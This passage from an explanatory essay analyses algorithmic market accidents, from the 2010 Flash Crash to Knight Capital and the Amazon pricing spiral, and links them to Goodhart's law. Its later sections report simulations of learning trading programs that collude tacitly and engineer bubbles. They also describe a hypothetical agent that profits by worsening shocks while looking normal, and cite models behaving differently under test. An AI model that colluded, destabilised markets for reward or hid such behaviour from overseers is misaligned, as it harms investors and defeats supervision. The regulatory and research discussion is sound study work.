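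By 2:45:28, the book contained offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. This safeguard acts when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to rise.

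Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Some small investors had left standing orders to sell if a share fell below a certain price, and the crash triggered these orders when there were few buyers. Consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to a study quoted by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Such prices came from stub quotes, which are offers that firms post at unrealistic prices because they don't expect anyone to accept them.

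Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

### How resale could speed up the selling

Under the 9% rule, the program sold faster when others traded more. If high-frequency traders resold the contracts they had just bought from it, the resales added to the volume, so the program sold more in the next minute.

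A simple model illustrates this feedback. Let S(t) be the program's sales in minute t, V(t) the total volume, B the volume that would have occurred without the program, and h the number of times other traders resell each contract within the same minute:

S(t) = 0.09 · V(t−1)

V(t) = B + (1 + h) · S(t)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives S(t) = 0.09B + 0.09(1 + h) · S(t−1). If 0.09(1 + h) is less than 1, sales settle at 0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + h)). If it is 1 or more, they grow without limit.

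**Illustration with invented numbers: B = 10,000 contracts a minute**

| Resales of each contract (h) | Program's sales settle near | Total volume settles near | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 a minute | 11,000 a minute | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 1,960 a minute | 21,700 a minute | 40 minutes |
| 8 | 4,740 a minute | 52,600 a minute | 20 minutes |
| 11 | No limit | No limit | 11 minutes |

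The threshold is at h ≈ 10.1. Even below it, going from five resales to eight more than doubles the program's rate of selling, although nobody new has decided to buy and hold the contracts.

The real sale also took about 20 minutes, but the third row matches it because of the value chosen for B. Nobody has measured h, which surely varied from minute to minute. The model also leaves out prices and the many traders who sold because they were alarmed.

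The pace of the sale depended heavily on the day's trading volume. On the three days before the crash, an average of about 5,900 E-minis traded per minute. At 9% of that rate, selling 75,000 would have taken over two hours. The same instruction that would have sold the contracts fairly slowly on Wednesday therefore sold them very fast on Thursday afternoon. Only part of Thursday's extra volume can have come from resale, because trading had been unusually busy even before the program started.

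### The seller's share of the market

CME Group objected to the regulators' account on 1 October 2010. It pointed out that the seller's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The seller made more than half of its sales as prices rose, and accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. CME Group called the orders legitimate hedging and said other traders did not know their total size.

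The timing agrees with the staff report, which says the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the remaining 40,000 in about seven minutes, so it must have been selling more than twice as fast as before. Prices rose anyway because buyers had returned, so the program's rate of selling alone cannot explain which way the market moved.

CME's comparison with total volume is less convincing. Most of that volume came from traders who bought contracts and soon resold them, so it is a poor measure of how many contracts anyone was willing to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and that slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, among investors building up large positions, sellers wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than buyers wanted to buy. A sale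 of 35,000 contracts was very large compared with what the intermediaries would hold.

The program's share of trading was less than 5%, although it was supposed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. Because the target was based on the previous minute, the program's share fell whenever trading sped up. For this delay alone to reduce the share to 5%, volume would have had to grow by 80% every minute. It seems more likely that the program also limited its sales in some other way, or that some of its orders went unfilled.

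### Whether the orders were passive

Waddell & Reed gave its trading records, which the bank Barclays certified, to Nanex, a market data firm in Illinois, according to the trade magazine ai-CIO. Nanex concluded that the algorithm was "very well behaved" and stopped selling completely when prices fell sharply. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Nanex's main finding was that the program never took liquidity and did most of its selling after the market had reached its lowest point.

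Menkveld and Yueshen, who also had data from the seller, found instead that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. Limit orders set a minimum price, while market orders take liquidity by accepting whatever price is available. Kirilenko and colleagues mention both findings without resolving the conflict, but if Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the program cannot have been wholly passive.

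Passive selling can also weaken a market. A passive sell order doesn't push the price down directly, but whoever buys the contract may then want to sell it. Someone had to buy the 35,000 contracts the program sold by 2:45, whichever kind of order it used.

Nanex blamed the firms that resold the contracts. It said they repeatedly "slammed the market with 2,000 or more contracts as fast as they could", until the pause stopped them. This explains the sudden drops better than the program's steady selling does, but not why these firms had so many contracts to sell. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, told ai-CIO that the sale was "just one domino", but the first to fall. In his official statement, *Crash Cart* (2010), he said there was "no one culprit".

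Nanex also believed that floods of quotes helped set off the crash. Executives at the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rejected this, saying that prices fell while firms were withdrawing quotes (Financial Planning, *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*).

*Anatomy of the Flash Crash*, a 2013 paper by the economist Albert Menkveld, partly reconciles the two sides. Its conclusion, quoted in Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013), is that the seller's trades did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the pause, but that about 300 milliseconds after those trades, other traders sold heavily and the price dropped sharply. Menkveld wrote that, on one reading, the crash came from the interaction between traders and can't be attributed to any one of them.

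### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash. They used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes identifying the accounts on each side. For each second, they measured how the change in the 16 high-frequency traders' combined holdings related to price changes in that second and the previous twenty. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the days before it.

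The high-frequency traders tended to buy during seconds when the price was rising and sell during seconds when it was falling. Traditional intermediaries do the opposite, which cushions price movements. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had accumulated earlier, and prices dropped considerably further. The slower intermediaries held their contracts until after the pause.

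This is strong evidence against a sudden malfunction in the high-frequency traders' programs. Their trading may still have done harm, because the same habit of selling quickly into a falling market can do little damage on a calm day and a lot when there are few buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim to have separated cause from effect, because prices and traders' holdings influence each other. Their data also contain only completed trades, so they could not see offers that traders withdrew.

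This paper's agreement with the staff report is not independent confirmation, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the paper and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

In a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer a further explanation and call their evidence for it "suggestive". Arbitrageurs normally connect the futures market with the stock market, so a large seller of E-minis can indirectly reach buyers of shares. If that connection broke down, the seller had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. This could explain why the price fell so far in one of the world's most liquid markets, though it does not explain why the arbitrageurs stopped.

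### Navinder Sarao and the complete order book

In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. He had used modified trading software for spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, he had placed large orders to sell E-minis at prices too high for anyone to accept immediately. The CFTC held him partly responsible for the excess of sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

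Sarao's guilty plea established that he had spoofed, but not that his spoofing had caused the crash. He had been trading this way since 2009, so his methods alone do not explain why the market collapsed that afternoon.

Aldrich and colleagues examined the effect of such orders using the complete E-mini order book, with times accurate to a millisecond. Sell orders increasingly outnumbered buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the current one, as Sarao's method would produce. On several sample days, they found little or no relationship between imbalances at such distant prices and later price movements, and concluded that Sarao was probably not a necessary cause of the crash. However, they could not rule out that some trading program had responded to these distant orders.

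The regulators' data were consistent with their explanation that a large, fast sale in an already unsettled market caused the crash. They also built a simulation in which such a sale could cause a flash crash without any important news. This shows that their explanation is possible, but they acknowledge that others could also fit. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the sale, and researchers don't have the code of the other trading programs.

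Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with 9 August 2011, the exchange's busiest day for messages. Markets were under similar strain that day, and message traffic was about as heavy or heavier. Prices did not collapse in the same way, so heavy traffic alone was not enough to cause a crash.

The published data also had a fault. Starting at about the same time as the crash, reports of some SPY trades reached the public later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the prices they saw, or the reports may have been late only because of heavy trading. If the first explanation is correct, the five-second pause may have contributed less to the recovery than CME claimed.

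In response to the charges against Sarao, CME Group (2015) said that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the staff report, which begins its account with a sale of futures.

### An incomplete instruction

According to the regulators, Waddell & Reed's program followed its instructions exactly, selling in proportion to the previous minute's volume until it had sold 75,000 contracts. It did not try different ways of selling, compare the results or change its rule. Selection favoured falling over in Sims's creatures, but nothing similarly favoured selling into a crash, so repeated use would not have made the program better at disrupting markets.

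The program literally executed an incomplete instruction. The 2020 definition of specification gaming can cover this if read loosely, but the program found no exploit, because it had no score to raise and did not search.

Waddell & Reed got the hedge it wanted, so the result was not a complete failure. The company presumably also wanted a reasonable price, and ai-CIO reports that the algorithm was designed to avoid pushing the price down. But Menkveld calculated that the large order's effect on the price cost the seller an extraordinary amount. The Los Angeles Times (2010) quotes the company as saying that it "was affected negatively by the market activity of May 6".

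The rule used volume as a proxy for liquidity, specifically for how many contracts other people were willing to buy near the current price. This usually works, because busy markets tend to have more buyers. But in the seconds before the pause on 6 May, volume was very high while the offers to buy had almost disappeared. If two high-frequency traders passed one contract back and forth ten times, the rule counted it as ten contracts' worth of demand. The cleaning robot's fan and dust sensor had the same weakness.

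The company could have added a minimum price, but this might have stopped the sale in a falling market, when the fund most needed its hedge. It could also have tied the sales to the number of contracts buyers were offering to buy. That number had fallen below 1% of its morning level by 2:45:28, so the program would have slowed almost to a halt. However, traders can withdraw such offers, and a spoofer can fake them.

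The instruction may have been more complete than the phrase "without regard to price or time" suggests. ai-CIO mentions a price floor below which the program would not sell, and Nanex says it stopped during sharp falls. Menkveld found that the seller did not follow the volume target "blindly" and timed some trades to benefit from brief price rises, although volume still drove the strategy.

The label also applies only to this program. Dozens of other firms ran programs with their own instructions, and according to ai-CIO those programs also traded as their designers intended. The market as a whole had no instruction to avoid crashing.

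The exchanges later adopted a plan that prevents trades in individual shares outside set price bands and pauses trading to allow for larger, justified price changes, according to a 2026 SEC notice. The bands apply to every order, even if the program that sent it ignores price.

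## Other runaway market algorithms, and trading programs that learn

The selling program of 6 May 2010 followed its rule correctly in a market that the rule did not suit. Other accidents began with faulty code, a typing error, or rules that reacted to one another and produced extreme results. These programs all followed fixed instructions, but economists have since begun to simulate markets in which trading programs learn their own strategies, and some of those programs came to behave like a cartel.

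### A forgotten function and a typing error

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC explained why in an order of October 2013. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router, which sent customers' orders to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg back on.

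Power Peg was meant to send small orders until it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that kept track of filled shares to another part of the program, so Power Peg kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. In response to 212 customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

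This was an ordinary bug. No search had favoured the behaviour, and Knight's own measure of success, profit, showed the failure at once.

The fall in European share prices on 2 May 2022 began with a trader's mistake. According to penalty notices that British regulators published in 2024, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader had typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, and each unit was worth about $7,650. The trader dismissed a pop-up warning that was 711 lines long, with only 18 lines visible without scrolling.

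Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let $189 billion through to an execution algorithm, which began selling it in portions over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and Sweden's main share index briefly fell by nearly 8%. The algorithm had worked as its designers intended on the order it received. The regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, mainly because its controls should have blocked such an order completely.

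### Falls with several causes

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar but soon recovered much of the loss. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found no single cause. Few people were trading at that hour. Banks that had sold currency options had to sell more sterling as it fell, to limit their losses, and the fall also triggered investors' standing orders to sell.

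The Chicago exchange paused trading in sterling futures, as it had paused the E-mini in 2010, and this safeguard may have made matters worse. Most sterling is traded directly between banks and other firms, and that trading continued. Some firms' programs used the futures price as a reference and appear to have stopped offering to buy sterling when that price disappeared.

Automated rules played a larger part in the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025, although news set it off. After President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000. Many traders had borrowed to make larger bets. Someone who puts down $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10%, so exchanges automatically sell such holdings shortly before that happens. These sales push the price down towards the level at which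 the next trader's bitcoin is sold.

The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed in a day. Binance, the largest exchange, also valued some of its customers' collateral at the prices on its own order book, using them as a proxy for the collateral's value. When buyers left that order book, one token designed to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents there while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. The exchange therefore closed positions whose collateral had lost little of its wider market value. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

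### The $23 million book about flies

Two pricing rules can drive prices up uncontrollably without any crash or bad news. In April 2011 a colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook by Peter Lawrence, on Amazon. Two booksellers were offering new copies, for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen followed the prices for several days and described them on his blog.

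Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's. The second then set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. After one round, the second seller's price p had become

1.2706 × 0.9983 × p ≈ 1.268 × p

So both prices rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, a price of $2.2 million grows 10.8-fold in ten days, to $23.7 million. The second seller's price did reach $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping, on 18 April. A price starting at $100 and always growing at this rate would have taken 52 days to get there. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and the second followed with $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much.

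Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. The first seller wanted to slightly undercut its rival. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if a customer ordered one, with the markup covering its costs and profit. He thought it relied on its good reviews to attract customers despite the higher price.

Two such rules raise prices without limit if, and only if, the product of their multipliers is above 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the product would have been about 0.9966, and prices would have fallen by a third of one per cent a day. Neither seller could have worked out the result from its own rule alone. A maximum price would have stopped the rise, but neither seller seems to have set one.

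### Traders that learned to hold back

These programs never changed their rules in response to profit. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates trading programs that do. Its market has at least two speculators, each controlled by its own reinforcement-learning program. Each period there is a new asset, and the speculators know exactly what it will be worth and choose how much to buy or sell. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random, and another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price.

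A small example shows why speculators would want to collude. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its current price and every unit bought raises the price by $1. Two speculators buy at the same time and both pay the final price.

**Illustration with invented numbers**

| | Units each buys | Rise in price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 4 | $8 | $16 |
| They act as a cartel | 3 | $6 | $18 |
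| One breaks ranks, the other holds back | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

The cartel earns more by buying less, but this leaves the price further from the asset's true value, which hurts everyone who relies on the price. Each member can gain $2.25 by buying more than agreed, so something must deter members from doing so. If one breach led to permanent full competition, restraint would be more profitable as long as a dollar in the next period was worth at least 53 cents now.

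The programs in the simulations used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values. The entry Q(s, x) estimates the total profit from trading amount x in situation s, including profit in later periods. Here the situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, x) + α · [profit + ρ · highest Q in the next situation]

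The number α sets the weight of new experience, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually picks the amount with the highest estimate. Sometimes it explores by picking at random, but less often as training goes on. The programs had no way to message each other, and their tables contained nothing about the other speculators.

Dou and colleagues found that the programs nevertheless earned more than competing traders would, through two different mechanisms.

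When there was little noise and many investors ignored news, past prices were a fairly good indicator of how aggressively the speculators had traded. Early in training, aggressive trading looked profitable because the other programs were still acting at random, but its profits fell as they all became aggressive. Through occasional exploration, the programs then learned that cautious trading earned more after moderate price movements. Once they all traded cautiously after such movements, prices kept moving moderately, so they stayed cautious. After a large price movement, aggressive trading was still the best response, so they all returned to it for a while. This worked as a punishment for abandoning cautious trading, although nobody had programmed one.

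When there was a lot of noise, the programs could not learn this pattern, but a bias in their learning still led them to trade cautiously. Suppose α = 0.1, future profit is ignored, and the estimated value is 10 for aggressive trading and 9 for cautious trading. One unlucky loss of 25 lowers the estimate for aggressive trading to 6.5. The program then chooses cautious trading and rarely tries aggressive trading, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain of 45 would raise the estimate to 13.5, but the program would keep trading aggressively, and later results would correct the error. Aggressive trades have the most variable results, so the programs drop them most often.

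The researchers call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In the second, each program learns a poor strategy, since it could earn more by trading more aggressively while the others held back, but the programs profit because they all make the same mistake.

Hall (2024) noted in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, that profits in some of the simulated markets were almost as high as those of a full cartel. How much a cartel gains depends on the market. In the example above, a cartel of two earns 12.5% more than two competitors, while a cartel of five would earn 80% more than five. Goldstein (2026) adds in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that profits rose clearly above the competitive level when noise was low or high, but not in between. Under both mechanisms, the market became less liquid and prices reflected the assets'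 values less accurately.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial writer Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without any agreement. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, as profits above the competitive level that each trader could briefly increase at the others' expense. They acknowledge that the learning bias might not count as collusion under a stricter definition from earlier research on pricing programs. The word doesn't change the effect on prices, but it matters in law because competition authorities normally look for communication or shared intent, and these programs had neither.

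Whether this is specification gaming is also debatable. The programs' only instruction was to maximise profit, and a firm that wanted nothing else would be satisfied. The public wants competitive prices but did not write the reward. Hall describes traders' profit as a proxy for what society wants from a market.

### Programs that plan a bubble

The basic programs react to past results. In a follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their speculators some ability to anticipate how today's trades would affect later prices. The paper also adds trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little capital to correct every wrong price.

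When an asset's value rises, the planning programs all buy heavily and push the price above the new value. The trend-followers buy in response to the rise. The speculators then sell to them at the inflated price, and the price falls back. In slides for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein describes the result as a bubble followed by a "crash-like reversal". The reactive programs did not produce this pattern. As before, nobody programmed the speculators to coordinate, and they exchanged no messages.

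This simulation comes closer to a learned flash crash than any real flash crash on record. The 2010 selling program gained nothing from the fall in prices, but these programs profit from price swings, and training reinforces whatever is profitable.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein is confident that the results carry over outside the laboratory. He argues that people may behave differently in an experiment, but AI programs "do not know the difference".

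That argument is good for a Q-learning table, which contains no information about where its prices come from, but weaker for language models. Breeden (2026), in the June speech *Agents of change*, cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests and in real situations. Even if a program behaves identically in both, the real market may differ from the simulated one. Evolved swimmers, for example, had no information that their water was simulated, but their strokes would still have failed in a real pool.

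The simulated market is much simpler than a real one. Its speculators know the true value of every asset, the rules never change, and no competitor enters or leaves. An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues calls the study qualitative and a proof of concept. It also says all the speculators used the same algorithm and settings, which helped both kinds of collusion but was not strictly necessary.

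The researchers expect real firms' programs to be similar too, partly because many firms build on the same underlying models. They also argue that no firm would gain by adopting a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This seems doubtful, because trading firms have spent heavily for decades to be slightly faster than their rivals, even though the rivals always caught up.

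Results from one type of learning program also don't necessarily apply to another. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. Investors based on language models held more varied beliefs, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict.

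Simulations show that simple learning programs can collude without communicating, under a fairly wide range of conditions. Researchers can't yet tell from market data whether this has happened on any exchange, or how large the effect would be there, because, as Goldstein notes, they don't know which traders use which algorithms.

### What regulators see

Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. But Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June speech that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that this could change quickly. She worried that programs responding similarly to the same events could amplify price swings, especially if their objectives drifted.

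In 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had described a more active danger. He imagined a trading program called "Flo" that predicts other traders' behaviour and learns that unstable markets offer the largest profits. It would have an incentive to make any shock worse, and might show no sign of this on a normal day. Hall presented this as a thought experiment and said he was not seeing such programs in the market.

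In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as it wrote in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

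In its November assessment, the committee still considered the use of autonomous agents limited in the most important financial functions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) cites an October survey of British financial firms, in which about 80% used agents to support decisions that people still made. Agents could act within set limits at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. The survey covered financial services in general, so the share of trading firms that let an agent trade freely could be higher or lower.

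### Circuit breakers, kill switches and their limits

Exchanges and firms use several safeguards. American stock exchanges halt all trading if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13% and 20%. They did so four times in March 2020. Brokers in the United States must check orders against preset limits before sending them, and the SEC penalised Knight for inadequate checks. European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

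Hall wants trading programs to have internal loss limits as well as a human supervisor with a kill switch. Breeden raised the possibility of switches that would limit or stop AI trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse. She also asked whether programs' objectives could include public goals such as stability.

Stopping everything can cause problems too. If many firms rely on similar programs, a switch that turns them all off also removes most of the buyers. The sterling crash suggests that halting one market can disturb another that stays open. Staff also have to recognise the problem in time, and Knight's spent much of their 45 minutes looking for the fault while the router kept trading.

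Circuit breakers would not detect the collusion in the first set of simulations, because programs that trade too cautiously cause no sudden fall in prices. They keep prices slightly wrong all the time, and an exchange can't easily see that without knowing the right prices.

Testing may work better for this. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is building a simulated market in which central banks can watch language models manage portfolios. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are partners, and Breeden says the work should help identify which features of an agent's design cause herding. Hall proposes stress tests that search for conditions under which a program would profit from making a shock worse. He also suggests training the programs on the regulators' rule book, then testing whether they have learned to follow the rules or only to avoid getting caught.

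## What the cases share, and what the theory of proxies explains

The trading programs that learned to hold back maximised profit, as their designers had asked, much as Sims's creatures maximised their speed by falling over, but the selling program of 2010 did not maximise anything. The table compares these three cases with two circuits, only one of which worked, and a classifier that worked better in some hospitals than in others.

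| Case | What the designers specified | What they left out | Did a search find the behaviour? | Did they get the intended result? | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creature | High average ground speed over ten seconds | A rule that falling doesn't count | Yes | No | The way the creatures moved |
| Thompson's tone discriminator | A large difference in output between two tones, on one chip | Other chips and temperatures | Yes | Yes, on that part of that chip | Moving the circuit, heating it and cooling it |
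| Layzell's evolved radio | Strong output and a steady 25 kHz reading for 2 milliseconds | A rule that the circuit must generate the wave itself | Yes | No | An oscilloscope, which showed a weak, fluctuating output |
| Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector | Correct labels for X-rays from two hospital systems | Accuracy at other hospitals | Yes | Partly | X-rays from a third system, and training sets with altered disease rates |
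| Waddell & Reed's selling program | Sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of the previous minute's volume | A check on how many contracts buyers wanted | No | Partly: it got the hedge, but at a poor price | A market crash, then the trading records |
| Dou and colleagues' learned traders | Maximum profit | Competitive prices | Yes | Yes for a firm that wants only profit, no for the public | A comparison with the profits of competing traders |

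### Four possible common factors

Every row has an entry under "left out", but an omitted requirement doesn't set these cases apart, because almost any specification omits something, including those that work. Layzell used the same incomplete score in all 20 of his runs, and ten of them produced real oscillators. In the case of the learned traders, a firm that wants only profit has omitted nothing.

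Five of the six cases involve a search that rewards high scores. The selling program is the exception, because it followed a fixed rule and never compared different ways of selling. Knight Capital's order router and the two booksellers' pricing rules also involved no such search.

Some of these cases, but not all, may have arisen because the unintended route was easier than the intended one. This explanation fits the falling creature, which needs no controller, and the pneumonia detector, since a network can identify the hospital almost perfectly but pneumonia is much harder to detect. It fits the radio less well, because half the runs found the intended solution. The learned traders contradict it, at least in markets with little noise, where the programs first learned to trade aggressively, as competitors would, and learned the benefits of restraint only later. The tone discriminator doesn't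 fit either, because Thompson had no particular route in mind.

The last possible explanation is that the systems were tested under the same conditions as they were trained. This explains the tone discriminator, the radio and the pneumonia detector well. But a tall creature would also have scored highly by falling over in a new simulated landscape, so changing the landscape would not have revealed the problem. The selling program had no training, and a trial on a calmer day might well have gone smoothly.

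None of the candidate explanations covers all six cases, but a weaker description nearly does. In each case, a measurable quantity was a good guide to what somebody wanted in the situations people had in mind, but a poor guide in a situation they had not considered. A search led to that situation in five cases, and a turbulent market did in the sixth. Goodhart's law concerns failures of this kind.

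### The four forms of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular wording, about measures that become targets, came later from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between a measure and a goal can break:

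| Form | What breaks the link | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score reflects luck or error as well as merit | The radio, whose fluctuating signal happened to look steady during a very short test |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in unusual situations, where the usual relationship fails | Falling creatures; carbon atoms all at one point |
| Causal | Someone acts on the system and so changes the relationship | The program that deleted its target files; the selling program |
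| Adversarial | Another party with different goals takes advantage of the measure | Sarao's spoofed orders; the learned traders |

Manheim and Garrabrant's examples clarify some of these matches. A wind gauge can read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for, which is an extremal failure. Feldt's landing simulator failed similarly when a huge force rolled over to zero. Someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to put windmills may build so many that they change the wind, which is a causal failure. The selling program's trades likewise added to the volume that set its speed. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without improving learning, and the programs raised their scores in the same way by deleting the target files.

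Causal failures can be less obvious. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned score for written answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the score may come to reward length, and searching for high-scoring answers then produces long answers that are no better.

The adversarial form requires someone with goals of their own. Evolved circuits have no goals, so they don't fit it, even when their designs look clever. The learned traders fit only if one treats profit as society's proxy and the trading firms as the party with its own goals.

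The pneumonia detector fits the scheme awkwardly. Manheim and Garrabrant include prediction outside the original sample under the extremal form, but the detector failed because the X-rays came from somewhere else, not because its score became extreme. The tone discriminator fits awkwardly for the same reason, and it worked in its original place.

### Why the best score overstates the winner

The regressional form is the simplest to calculate. Let a candidate's score M be its true value V plus an independent error X:

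M = V + X

Suppose V and X both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and the same variance, and a candidate scores 4. Since V and X have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, each must contribute the same amount on average. The candidate's expected true value is therefore 2. More generally,

expected V, given a score of m = m · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If the error had three times the variance of the true value, the answer would be 1.

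A designer who expects 4 will be disappointed, but the top scorer is still the best choice, because a higher score means a higher expected value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form is the easiest to handle, since Bayes' rule gives the correct expectation. The correction changes which candidate wins only if some scores are more reliable than others. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this form just describes the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure and is beside the point of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant agree that it is unavoidable, but regard it as the most fundamental form.

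Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the error to depend on the true value. If a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the expected true value of candidates above a very high threshold m approaches

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b and c = 0 this is again m/2. They assume that the true value varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that assumption, a higher score can mean a lower expected true value. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −1/4.

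In the ordinary, "benign" case, the expected true value keeps rising as the threshold rises, but the score becomes less useful for choosing among the top candidates. In the example with both variances equal to 1, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.27 among those that score above 4.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. With heavy-tailed errors, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error increases, so very large errors are less rare.

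The table gives a candidate's expected true value for three kinds of independent error, assuming that half of all candidates are worth 0 and half are worth 2.

**Illustration with invented numbers: a random candidate is worth 1 on average**

| Score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (density ½·e^(−\|x\|)) | Power-law error (density 1/(1+\|x\|)³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.93 |
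| 4 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.03 |

To score 100, a good candidate needs an error of 98 and a bad one needs an error of 100. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 100 is vastly less likely than one of 98, so the candidate is almost certainly good. If they follow a power law, it is only about 6% less likely, so the search has found an extreme error and the score is almost no evidence of whether the candidate is good.

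Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and the true value has a finite average and a much lighter tail, then the expected true value falls back to the average of an unselected candidate as the required score rises. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

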